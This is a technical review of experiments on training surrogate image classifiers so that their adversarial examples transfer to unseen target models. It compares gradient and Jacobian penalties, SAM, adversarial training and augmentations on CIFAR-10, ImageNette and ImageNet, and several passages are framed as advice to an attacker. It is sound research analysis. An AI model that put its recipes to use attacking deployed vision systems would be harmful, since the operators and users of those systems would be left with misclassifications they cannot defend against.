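At 8/255, about 20% of the adversarial examples from the standard surrogate failed against the ResNet50, compared with only 4% of those from the surrogate with the input-gradient penalty. Either penalty nearly doubled the success rate of targeted attacks. Across four target models, three perturbation budgets, and both untargeted and targeted attacks, the Jacobian penalty beat standard training in all 24 comparisons and the input-gradient penalty did so in 22. These comparisons aren't independent, but the error bars at 8/255 are much smaller than most of the gains.

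The penalties improved transfer with little or no gain in accuracy. Test accuracy was 94.4% for the standard surrogate, 92.8% for the one with the input-gradient penalty, and 94.5% for the one with the Jacobian penalty. The mixup and CutMix surrogates were more accurate than all three but transferred far worse.

The ranking was the same with AutoAttack at 8/255 against the ResNet50, where the success rate was 62.9% from the standard surrogate, 85.9% with the input-gradient penalty and 78.9% with the Jacobian penalty. The penalties also help against the VGG16 that was adversarially trained with a very small budget, which resists ordinary transfer. Matching the target's training had raised success against this model from 51.3% to 77.0%, while the input-gradient penalty reached 91.2% and the Jacobian penalty 83.5%.

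### Why the effect can change sign at a small budget

The input-gradient penalty failed in two cases, both against DenseNet121 at 4/255, where untargeted success fell by 7 points and targeted success by 6. The untargeted drop is probably real, because it is larger than the error bars of about 2 points on each rate.

One explanation is that smoothness matters little at small budgets, as the theory suggests, and the input-gradient penalty didn't improve the gradient's direction at the original image. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and a standard VGG16's was 0.139 with the penalty and 0.141 without it. The Jacobian penalty raised the cosine to 0.185, and that surrogate did better than the one trained with the input-gradient penalty on all four targets at 4/255. At 16/255, the order reversed on all four. This fits the idea that alignment matters more at small budgets.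 But alignment doesn't fully explain the results, because the input-gradient penalty raised success against the VGG16 from 42.3% to 55.6% at 4/255 without raising the cosine.

A second explanation is that the penalized surrogate is harder to fool. The penalty reduces how much a small change to the input can raise the loss, so a 4/255 attack may fail to fool even the surrogate on some images. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer as successful only if the surrogate errs too, so those images count as failures against every target. The results support this explanation. At 4/255, success from the standard surrogate ranged from 42.3% to 70.7% across the four targets, but with the input-gradient penalty it ranged only from 55.6% to 63.7%, as if capped just above 60%. Such a cap would lower success most against DenseNet121, the easiest target. Success from adversarially trained surrogates likewise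 rose against the ResNet50 and fell against DenseNet121.

An attacker could tell the two explanations apart by checking how often the adversarial examples fool the surrogate itself. If the cap is responsible, a weaker penalty should restore the lost success at 4/255 but reduce the gain at larger budgets. The published success rates cover only one strength of each penalty, so they don't show which strength works best at each budget.

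### ImageNette and the spread between seeds

On ImageNette, both penalties beat standard training in every comparison, including those at 4/255. The cap explanation predicts this, because success at 4/255 was so low (at most 17.5% from the standard surrogate) that a cap would rarely matter. The table gives untargeted success at 8/255, with error bars over three seeds.

| Target | Standard (%) | Input-gradient penalty (%) | Jacobian penalty (%) |
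|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 62.5 ± 14.3 | 68.5 ± 2.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 42.7 ± 3.5 | 85.6 ± 9.0 | 87.0 ± 0.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.3 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 16.4 | 67.6 ± 3.6 |
| Xception | 18.5 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 14.0 | 56.0 ± 5.6 |

The gains are much larger than on CIFAR-10, partly because the standard surrogate leaves more room for improvement. Success against MobileNetV2 more than tripled. But results for the input-gradient penalty vary widely between seeds. An attacker who trains a single surrogate could get one whose examples fool MobileNetV2 about half the time or four times in five. Either would be far better than a standard surrogate, but three seeds are too few to rank the two penalties on this dataset.

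Smoothness is unlikely to explain the spread, because Zhang and colleagues report that the smoothness of the penalized surrogates varied little between seeds. Their transfer could still differ by tens of points. One possible cause is that either flatter scores or higher confidence can lower the input-gradient penalty, so different seeds may produce different mixtures of the two. Only flatter scores lower the Jacobian penalty. This explanation would fit the Jacobian penalty's smaller error bars, but nobody has tested it in these experiments.

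### Penalizing gradients with respect to the weights

Training can also penalize the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, by minimizing L(θ) + (λ/2)‖∇L(θ)‖². Theoretical work from 2022 by Benoit Dherin and others suggests that this penalty also shrinks the input gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that this effect is weak and unreliable. The penalty made surrogates smoother than standard training did, but less smooth than the input-side penalties did, especially on CIFAR-10.

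Transfer was just as uneven. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the success rate against the ResNet50 rose to 94.2%, about the same as with the Jacobian penalty. At 4/255 against DenseNet121, it fell to 62.8%, with an error bar of 10.9 points. On ImageNette at 8/255, it rose from 28.7% to 33.3% against VGG16, but this is not evidence of a gain because the error bar was 9.9 points. SAM, which also acts on the weights, improved transfer much more consistently.

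### Earlier evidence on penalties and regularization

The idea that penalized networks make good surrogates came from earlier work on defense. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained small convolutional networks on images of digits and letters from MNIST, Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and notMNIST. For each dataset, they compared an undefended network with three defended ones, one each trained with adversarial training, an input-gradient penalty, and defensive distillation, which uses an earlier network's output probabilities as labels. They crafted adversarial examples on each network and tested them on all four.

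Adversarial examples from the network trained with a gradient penalty fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, they even fooled a network that combined the penalty with adversarial training. Examples from the other networks transferred poorly to the penalized networks, which were the hardest to fool this way when the perturbations were large. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that gradient regularization might be useful for attack as well as defense.

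Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked with a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. The surrogate's curvature doesn't affect such a step, so the attack's success must come from a better direction at the original image. That is a little surprising, because the later CIFAR-10 measurements showed no gain in cosine from the input-gradient penalty. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, though. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the same architecture for surrogate and target, and they penalized the squared length of the gradient. Squaring weakens the penalty late in training, because for a confident network the squared penalty pulls on the weights with a force proportional to u², while the ordinary loss and the unsquared penalty pull with a force proportional to u.

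The perturbation budgets were also much larger. Ross and Doshi-Velez used 0.3 of the pixel range in adversarial training, nearly ten times 8/255. Changes that large can make a digit start to look like a different digit. In separate experiments with iterative targeted attacks, they found that images crafted on the penalized network often resembled the target class, and they ran a pilot study with 11 people to check this impression. If an altered 3 really looks like an 8, its success against other networks is little evidence that those networks share weaknesses.

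Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also studied regularization of the surrogate in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, comparing weakly and strongly regularized versions of many models. They tested logistic regression, support vector machines, ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They concluded that adversarial examples typically transfer better from less complex surrogates, which are usually the more strongly regularized ones. They argue that a complex model has an irregular loss, so the attack ends in a local optimum that exists only in that model. Such an example may not fool even the same type of classifier trained on different data.

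For the linear models, the benefit of regularization can't come from a smoother loss. Demontis and colleagues maximize the loss −y·f(x), where y is +1 or −1 and f is the classifier's score. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of this loss is −y·w at every point, so the loss has no curvature with or without regularization. Regularization can help only by changing the direction of w. It probably does so by making w depend less on chance features of the training sample, which would bring w closer to the weights of a target trained on other data. The linear results are therefore evidence about gradient similarity, and only the neural-network results are relevant to smoothness.

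Zhang and colleagues dispute the general rule that more regularization makes a better surrogate. They point out that adversarial training with a large perturbation budget produces very smooth surrogates whose adversarial examples transfer poorly.

### Weight decay on the surrogate

In a linear model, weight decay is a Jacobian penalty. The gradient of w·x + b with respect to x is w, so the weight decay term (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ/2 times the squared norm of the Jacobian. Ridge regression and support vector machines include this term by definition, so the linear comparisons by Demontis and colleagues directly test weight decay on surrogates. In those comparisons, adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates trained with more weight decay.

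The equivalence doesn't hold in deep networks. Most convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a fixed mean and spread. Halving the weights that feed such a layer doesn't change the network's output, so weight decay can't flatten the scores just by shrinking those weights. Instead, a training step of the same size changes smaller weights by a larger proportion, so weight decay acts somewhat like a higher learning rate. Zimmer and Karame cite a 2024 result by Francesco D'Angelo and others that links the product of learning rate and weight decay to an implicit Jacobian penalty. If that link is strong enough, more weight decay should make a deep surrogate's adversarial examples transfer better too. The penalty experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette didn't vary weight decay, so they can't confirm this.

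### Training settings of the target

Zimmer and Karame varied the target's weight decay rather than the surrogate's. They trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time: the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.4, weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, momentum from 0.8 to 0.99, and batch size from 32 to 2,048. They attacked each target at 8/255 with adversarial examples crafted on ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings (a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005).

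The targets were either single networks or groups of networks that average their scores. The networks in a group were either all trained on the full dataset or each trained on a separate part of it. The table gives the effect of the learning rate on a single network and on a group of three trained on separate, randomly chosen parts.

| Target's learning rate | Single network: accuracy (%) | Single network: attack success (%) | Group of three: accuracy (%) | Group of three: attack success (%) |
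|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93 | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 100 | 92 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 69 | 83 | 34 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 52 | 75 | 38 |

Zimmer and Karame report that a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. This figure is the percentage-point drop from 98% to 34% in the group of three between the highest learning rate and 0.001. Accuracy falls by 9 points over the same range. Measured from the default learning rate, the drop is 59 points. A single network gets much less protection at the same learning rate, and almost none until the rate is below 0.01.

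Weaker weight decay also protected the target. At a weight decay of 0.000002, 1/250 of the default, groups trained on separate parts of the data resisted 65% of the adversarial examples, compared with about 42% at the default settings, and had an accuracy of 77%. Groups trained on the full dataset resisted only about 27%. A larger batch had a similar effect. At a batch size of 2,048, groups trained on separate data resisted 64% and those trained on the full dataset 26%. Lower momentum helped groups trained on separate data (51%) but did almost nothing for those trained on the full dataset (4%).

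On ImageNet, the learning rate had a much smaller effect. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered attack success from 89% to 80% and accuracy from 69% to 47%, a trade-off an operator would be unlikely to accept. Higher learning rates also protected better against query-based attacks, so lowering the rate to reduce transfer can make the target more vulnerable to those attacks.

These results are only indirect evidence about surrogates, because the sweep changed the target's training and kept the surrogates at their default settings. A low learning rate or weak weight decay also made the target's training less like the surrogates', and this mismatch may explain part of the protection. Gradient similarity is symmetric, though, so a surrogate trained with very weak weight decay should align just as poorly with a default target. It would probably also be less smooth, and both changes should reduce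 transfer. An attacker therefore has good reason not to go far below the usual weight decay. The sweep offers little guidance on going above it, because the attack already fooled a single network trained with default settings every time, so its success rate could not rise.

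## How far smoothness and similarity explain the results

Zhang and colleagues used smoothness and gradient similarity to explain why a little adversarial training makes a surrogate better but a lot makes it worse. They then ran a regression to test whether these two quantities explain the results for all the training methods they had tried.

### The adversarial-training curve

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured the rise and fall on the full ImageNet. Their surrogates were publicly released, adversarially trained ResNet50s. The training budget, which limits the total length of the perturbation, ranged from 0 (standard training) to 5. They crafted targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 images at 16/255, using 300 rounds of a strong attack that raises the chosen class's score. The table gives targeted success rates for three of the training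 budgets. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text descriptions.

| Target | Budget 0 (%) | Budget 0.1 (%) | Budget 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Changing every value of a 224×224 color image by 16/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 24, which is roughly 240 times a training budget of 0.1.

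The best amount of surrogate robustness depends on the target and the attack. Success against every convolutional target peaked at a surrogate training budget near 0.1, but the transformers were easier to fool with examples from more robust surrogates. Against targets adversarially trained with a budget of 3, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust. When the attack used cross-entropy instead of the class score as its loss, success against Xception went from 10.4% to 54.0% to 60.4% across the three budgets in the table, so it was still rising at 1.

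Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They attribute the rise to the early gains in smoothness and the fall to the continuing loss of similarity.

Springer and colleagues explain the curve by shared features instead. They argue that slightly robust networks rely on image features that every other network also uses, and that very robust networks ignore many of those features. To test this, they altered an image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a different image, then measured how similarly the target's last hidden layer responded to the two. With Xception as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.46 for the standard surrogate, 0.59 for a surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.40 for one trained with a budget of 5. But this test is itself a transfer attack, with the same optimizer and the same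 limit of 16/255, so anything that helps ordinary transfer, including smoothness, should also raise the similarity.

The two explanations largely overlap for the fall in transfer, because a network that ignores the features other networks use will probably also have gradients that point in different directions from theirs. They differ on the rise. If smoothness causes it, the gain should be small at small perturbation budgets and grow with the budget. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Adversarial training of the ImageNette surrogate roughly doubled untargeted success against MobileNetV2 at 4/255, from 7.6% to 15.3%, and tripled it at 8/255, from 18.3% to 59.3%. This evidence isn't decisive, because a slightly robust surrogate is also harder to fool at 4/255, which could limit the attack's success there whatever features the surrogate uses.

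### Correlations across the surrogates

For each target and perturbation budget, Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly each of four surrogate properties correlates with attack success. The correlation coefficient is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The table gives the coefficient's range for each property across four targets and three budgets.

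| Property of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Test accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| How often the attack fools the surrogate | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.16 to 0.15 |

The coefficients for smoothness are positive, which makes sense only if Zhang and colleagues scored a smaller Hessian eigenvalue as more smoothness.

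They then fitted a linear regression, separately for each target and budget:

success ≈ a + b₁·smoothness + b₂·similarity

Smoothness and similarity together account for 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer success on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding accuracy and the fooling rate raises those shares by at most 5 percentage points. VGG16 is a target on both datasets, so it allows a direct comparison between them. The share for each property alone is the square of its published correlation.

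| VGG16 target, budget | Similarity alone (%) | Smoothness alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 85 | 38 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77 | 49 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 67 | 60 | 89 |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 75 | 17 | 85 |
| ImageNette, 8/255 | 69 | 22 | 84 |
| ImageNette, 16/255 | 58 | 27 | 78 |

In the first row, the single shares add up to well over 92%, so smoothness and similarity must overlap. The size of the overlap follows from the published figures. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two properties with success, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

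R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where R² is the share that both explain together. Solving for r₁₂ gives about 0.42 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at all three budgets. (The equation has a second solution, but it changes with the budget, and the true value can't.) The same calculation for all eight targets gives values between 0.09 and 0.42.

So the smoother surrogates tended to have slightly more similar gradients. Zhang and colleagues call the joint effect a trade-off, which is accurate for adversarial training and label smoothing, since both increase smoothness and reduce similarity. But on CIFAR-10, mixup and CutMix mostly lowered both properties, and the Jacobian penalty raised both. An attacker can therefore sometimes increase one without reducing the other.

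### Why smoothness matters more at larger budgets

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between similarity and transfer success fell for all four targets as the perturbation budget grew, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose. On ImageNette, the changes were mostly slight. The theory predicts this shift toward smoothness, because a smoother surrogate should stay aligned with the target over a longer path.

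A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose the cosine between the surrogate's current gradient and the target's starts at c and then fades by a constant proportion per unit of distance, reaching 37% of c after a distance ℓ. A smoother surrogate has a larger ℓ. If the target's gradient keeps a constant length ‖gₜ‖, an attack path of length r raises the target's loss by

‖gₜ‖ · c·ℓ·(1 − e^(−r/ℓ))

When r is much shorter than ℓ, the rise is almost exactly ‖gₜ‖·c·r, the first-order result, which does not depend on ℓ. When r is much longer than ℓ, the rise levels off at ‖gₜ‖·c·ℓ, so doubling ℓ increases it as much as doubling c.

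In this example, one surrogate has c = 0.14 and ℓ = 1, and a smoother but less aligned one has c = 0.10 and ℓ = 3. The path lengths below come from changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, and ‖gₜ‖ is 1.

| Path length | Rise in target's loss, better-aligned surrogate | Rise in target's loss, smoother surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (4/255) | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| 1.74 (8/255) | 0.115 | 0.132 |
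| 3.48 (16/255) | 0.136 | 0.206 |

Adversarial examples from the better-aligned surrogate transfer slightly better at the smallest budget but clearly worse at the largest. The two gradient penalties showed the same reversal on CIFAR-10. The model would also explain why the best amount of adversarial training varies with the attack's budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might choose a different balance of smoothness and similarity for each budget.

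Smoothness and similarity together explained 88% of the variance for DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 77% at 16/255. A ceiling effect may account for some of this drop. At 16/255, several surrogates fooled DenseNet121 more than 98% of the time, so real differences between them hardly show up in the success rate.

### What the regression can and cannot show

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many surrogates they included in the regression. They describe 48 settings per dataset, not counting combinations of methods, with three seeds each. All the surrogates for a dataset share one architecture, and many differ only in the strength of a single trick. The four targets received the same adversarial images. The twelve regressions per dataset therefore provide much weaker evidence than twelve independent confirmations would.

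The surrogates also fall into groups. Heavily mixed networks have low similarity and transfer badly, and penalized networks are smooth and transfer well. A line through two such groups can explain most of the variance and still rank the members of one group poorly. For example, SAM made surrogates less smooth than the input-gradient penalty did, yet they transferred better in nearly every comparison on CIFAR-10, though worse in most comparisons on ImageNette.

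The near-zero correlation for accuracy applies to a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogates to be accurate, and the CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy they list all scored between 92.7% and 96.1%. Within that range, an extra point of accuracy makes little difference to transfer. Examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy might well transfer much worse, but the regression includes no such surrogate. The result for fooling rate has the same limitation, because a strong attack fools nearly every undefended surrogate.

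The first-order argument already implies a high correlation for similarity, so the regression at 4/255 comes close to checking a Taylor expansion. The result is still useful, because the first-order approximation could have broken down within 4/255 and evidently didn't. But it doesn't explain why one training recipe produces better alignment than another, and training changes many things at once. Two networks that have learned similar things will have similar gradients and share adversarial examples, and the regression can't separate the effect of the gradients from that of whatever else the networks share.

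Changing the attack while keeping the surrogate fixed avoids part of this problem. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) replaced the gradient at each step with an average of gradients from nearby points, which smooths out local irregularities in the surrogate's loss, and reported stronger transfer attacks. The surrogate's weights were the same, so the improvement can't come from a difference in what the network had learned. But averaging may also improve the gradient's direction at the original image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

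An attacker can't measure similarity to a hidden target in advance, which leaves only smoothness. Smoothness alone accounts for between 17% and 60% of the variance, depending on the target and budget. The attacker might use similarity to a public model instead, but the regression has separate coefficients for each target, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether coefficients fitted on one target predict success against another. The default targets also had standard training. When the target was trained with mixup, the surrogate with the higher similarity transferred worse, so the relation between similarity and transfer may not hold for targets trained in other ways.

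### The dispute over generalization

A competing view is that surrogates that generalize better also transfer better. The two properties are similar, since transfer concerns new models and generalization concerns new images. In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia prove bounds on the difference between an attack's transfer rates on training and test images. They conclude that limiting the norms of the network's layers could improve transfer. In their experiments, transfer improved both with such limits and with early stopping (ending training before the network fits its training set completely).

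The bounds don't support the general rule that better generalization means better transfer. A small generalization gap means only that a transfer rate measured on training images will be about the same on new ones. Suppose attacks from one surrogate succeed on 60% of training images and 50% of test images, and attacks from another succeed on 20% of both. The second surrogate has no gap, but its attacks transfer less often.

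The experimental evidence is harder to dismiss, but an experiment with spectral normalization alone can't show whether smoothness or better generalization helped the attacker. Spectral normalization caps the factor by which each layer can amplify its input. In a plain network, the product of these factors limits how steeply the scores can change with the image. Eighteen layers could amplify a small change 5.6 times with a factor of 1.1, but not at all with a factor of 1. Spectral normalization is therefore an indirect Jacobian penalty, as Zhang and colleagues point out, although the product is a loose limit. It also improves generalization. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) reports that it raised the test accuracy of adversarially trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 11 points.

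Zhang and colleagues answer with counterexamples. For seven of their CIFAR-10 surrogates, the table lists the gap between training and test accuracy and the success rate of untargeted attacks against the ResNet50 at 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | Generalization gap (points) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, strongest | 3.87 | 31.3 |
| CutMix, strongest | 4.06 | 19.5 |
| Cutout, strongest | 4.21 | 63.9 |
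| SAM | 4.80 | 97.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 5.54 | 94.1 |
| Standard | 5.60 | 79.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 7.24 | 96.0 |

No rule based on the gap alone fits all seven rows. The augmentations with the smallest gaps transfer worst, and the input-gradient penalty, with the largest gap, transfers very well. But SAM has a fairly small gap and excellent transfer, which is consistent with Wang and Farnia's account.

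The CIFAR-10 gap between training and test accuracy also adds almost no new information. Every surrogate in the table classified at least 99.99% of its training images correctly, so its gap is almost exactly its test error rate, and accuracy was nearly unrelated to transfer success in the regression. The ImageNette gaps are worse evidence. The strongest mixup surrogate has a gap of −13.35 points, with 84.2% training accuracy and 97.6% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues presumably measured its training accuracy on the mixed images, which are much harder to classify than ordinary ones, so its gap isn't comparable with that of a standard network.

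These counterexamples refute the claim that better generalization always means better transfer, but not the weaker claim that it helps when the training distribution stays the same, because mixup and CutMix change that distribution and appear to reduce gradient similarity by doing so. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain the early-stopping result. Early stopping changes neither the images nor the labels, and it isn't a direct penalty on the Jacobian.

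*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* found that adversarial examples from a large model transferred less well than those from a small one when both had good test performance. This is another reason to doubt that test performance alone determines transfer, even without augmentation. Demontis and colleagues' results with linear models suggest the opposite, because the regularization that made those models better surrogates should also help them generalize. A cleaner test would train identical networks on different amounts of data from the same distribution, which changes generalization without a penalty or augmentation, and measure smoothness and similarity alongside transfer.

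## Experiments that combine training methods

Penalizing the input gradient or the Jacobian makes a surrogate smoother, but only the Jacobian penalty also brought its gradients closer to the target's. Zhang and colleagues chose sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) as a second method to improve this alignment. Pierre Foret and others introduced this optimizer in 2020 to improve accuracy on new images.

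### The SAM update

Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss. SAM minimizes the highest loss found anywhere within a distance ρ of θ, so that all the neighboring weights have a low loss too. Finding that highest loss exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it in two parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and move the weights a distance ρ straight uphill: θ′ = θ + ρ·∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖
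2. Compute the gradient again at θ′, return to θ, and take an ordinary step using the second gradient: θ ← θ − η·(∇L(θ′) + λθ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The second gradient doubles the cost of training.

Suppose the loss has two valleys, each shaped like ½k·w², where w is the distance from the lowest point. One is narrow (k = 100) with a minimum loss of 0, and the other is wide (k = 1) with a minimum loss of 0.1. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its minimum is lower. Within a distance ρ = 0.1 of the lowest point, the highest loss is 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.105 in the wide one, so SAM favors the wide one.

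This flatness is with respect to the weights, whereas the smoothness in the transfer bounds is with respect to the pixels. No theorem connects flatness in the weights to better-aligned image gradients. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work that treats SAM as an approximation to Bayesian learning, and speculate that attacking one SAM surrogate is a little like attacking an ensemble.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) arrived at SAM while trying to explain why early stopping improves transfer. Early stopping helped equally when the surrogate's training images had been altered to contain mostly brittle features, which counts against the usual explanation that networks learn robust image features first and brittle ones later. Transfer peaked just after each cut in the learning rate, and when they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it. The sharpness of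 the loss around the weights dropped at the same times, then slowly rose again as transfer declined.

SAM keeps sharpness low throughout training, so it should make early stopping unnecessary, and Gubri and colleagues found that it did. They attacked nine CIFAR-10 targets at 4/255 from a ResNet50 surrogate. The average success rate was 56.7% with full ordinary training, 70.5% at the best epoch of ordinary training and 79.7% with SAM at its original setting, ρ = 0.05. Transfer was best at ρ = 0.4, twice the largest value researchers usually consider when training for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried no value above 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and their reported surrogate used 0.1, so their experiments may understate how much SAM can improve transfer on that dataset.

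### Choosing a combination without a target

An attacker can compare the gradients of their own surrogates without access to any target. Zhang and colleagues did this for every pair of training methods, using a single architecture for each dataset and averaging the cosine similarity over three pairs of models with different random seeds. SAM's gradients aligned better with those of every method than standard training's did. When pairs trained the same way are excluded, SAM was the closest match for every other method except the two input penalties and adversarial training, which aligned especially well with one another.

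Zhang and colleagues extend these comparisons to other architectures by the triangle inequality, which guarantees very little at angles as wide as these. A more promising justification is that networks trained on the same task share part of their gradient. If the rest of each gradient were unrelated to the others, the cosine between two models would be the product of their cosines with the shared direction. A method that increased a surrogate's shared part would then raise its similarity to every target by the same proportion. The cosines between ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10 partly fit this:

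| Target's training | Standard surrogate | Jacobian penalty | SAM | SAM and Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.185 | 0.196 | 0.219 |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.163 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.224 |

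SAM's cosine is 39% to 44% higher than the standard surrogate's for four of the six kinds of target. It is 13% higher for CutMix targets and 76% higher for mixup targets. SAM's good alignment in the same-architecture matrix therefore held for a different architecture, but this check covers only one pair of architectures on one dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also justified the combination with transfer results, noting that no single method was best on both datasets and that the weight-gradient penalty was consistently the worst. Those results came from the same targets on which they then tested the combination, so the selection wasn't entirely blind.

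### SAM with each penalty

The table gives PGD success rates for each method alone and combined, against a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 on ImageNette. All the targets had standard training.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, untargeted, 4/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, targeted, 8/255 (%) | ImageNette, untargeted, 8/255 (%) | ImageNette, targeted, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3 | 39.4 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
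| Input-gradient penalty | 62.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 33.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 41.4 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 74.7 | 58.7 | 28.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 64.7 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 83.1 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.0 |

Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty gave higher attack success than either method alone in 46 of the 48 comparisons across the two datasets. In the other two, it tied with SAM at almost 100%. The combination's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 95.2%, the same as SAM's.

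Used alone, SAM beat the Jacobian penalty in 18 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost all 24 on ImageNette. The difference in training is a more likely cause than the difference in path length. The ImageNette surrogates started from a network already trained on ImageNet without SAM, and 50 epochs of fine-tuning may not move the weights far enough to reach a flatter region. Path length could matter because a change of 8/255 to every value is a step of length 12.2 on an ImageNette image and 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the smoothness from the Jacobian penalty should matter more over a longer path. But within CIFAR-10, larger budgets favored SAM. In targeted attacks it lost to the Jacobian penalty on three of the four targets at 4/255 and won on all four at 16/255.

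Zhang and colleagues overstate how well SAM and the input penalties combine when they call them highly complementary. In the first column, SAM added 21.8 points to the success rate of a standard surrogate but only 8.9 to that of one with the Jacobian penalty. In the ImageNette untargeted column, it added 30.0 and 8.1. The gains are smaller partly because the surrogate with the penalty already had a success rate closer to 100%, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. If each method multiplied the odds of success independently of the other, the combination would reach about 88.5% in both columns, instead of 83.1% and 76.6%. Some overlap is expected because the Jacobian penalty and SAM both improve alignment.

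The input-gradient penalty combines less well with SAM at small budgets. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, SAM with this penalty did worse than SAM alone against all four targets, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. Its untargeted success ranged only from 58.2% to 65.4%. The range was similarly narrow for the penalty alone, and this again suggests that the attack often failed to fool the surrogate itself. At 16/255, the same surrogate reached at least 98.6% targeted success against every target. The best penalty for an attacker therefore depends on the budget.

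The gap between SAM and the combination is smaller with AutoAttack. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 at 4/255, SAM with the Jacobian penalty reached 69.8%, while SAM alone reached 66.1%, with an error bar of 8.6 points. On ImageNette the combination still led, reaching 74.3% against the VGG16 at 8/255, compared with 67.3% for the Jacobian penalty alone and 55.5% for SAM alone.

The VGG16 targets trained with augmentations or adversarial examples are a fairer test, because they played no part in the choice. Adversarial examples from the surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty fooled the targets trained with mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing between 94.5% and 97.6% of the time, compared with 69.3% to 79.5% for a standard surrogate. They fooled the target adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05 only 47.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a surrogate trained the same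 way as that target. Zhang and colleagues report that the best surrogate for every kind of target was one of the two combinations, so SAM with the input-gradient penalty must have done better against this target.

### Adding stronger attacks

A better surrogate would be less useful if a better attack could make up for a poor surrogate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding momentum to PGD, then adding both momentum and input diversity. The table gives targeted success against DenseNet121 at 8/255. These results come from a separate set of runs, so their baselines differ slightly from the earlier ones.

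| Attack | Standard surrogate (%) | SAM surrogate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 70.8 | 93.4 | 22.6 |
| With momentum | 76.1 | 96.4 | 20.3 |
| With momentum and input diversity | 87.5 | 96.8 | 9.3 |

The gap shrinks because the SAM surrogate has little room left to improve. Under plain PGD, the surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty reached 97.2%, so on this target the better surrogate improved transfer more than both additions to the attack did.

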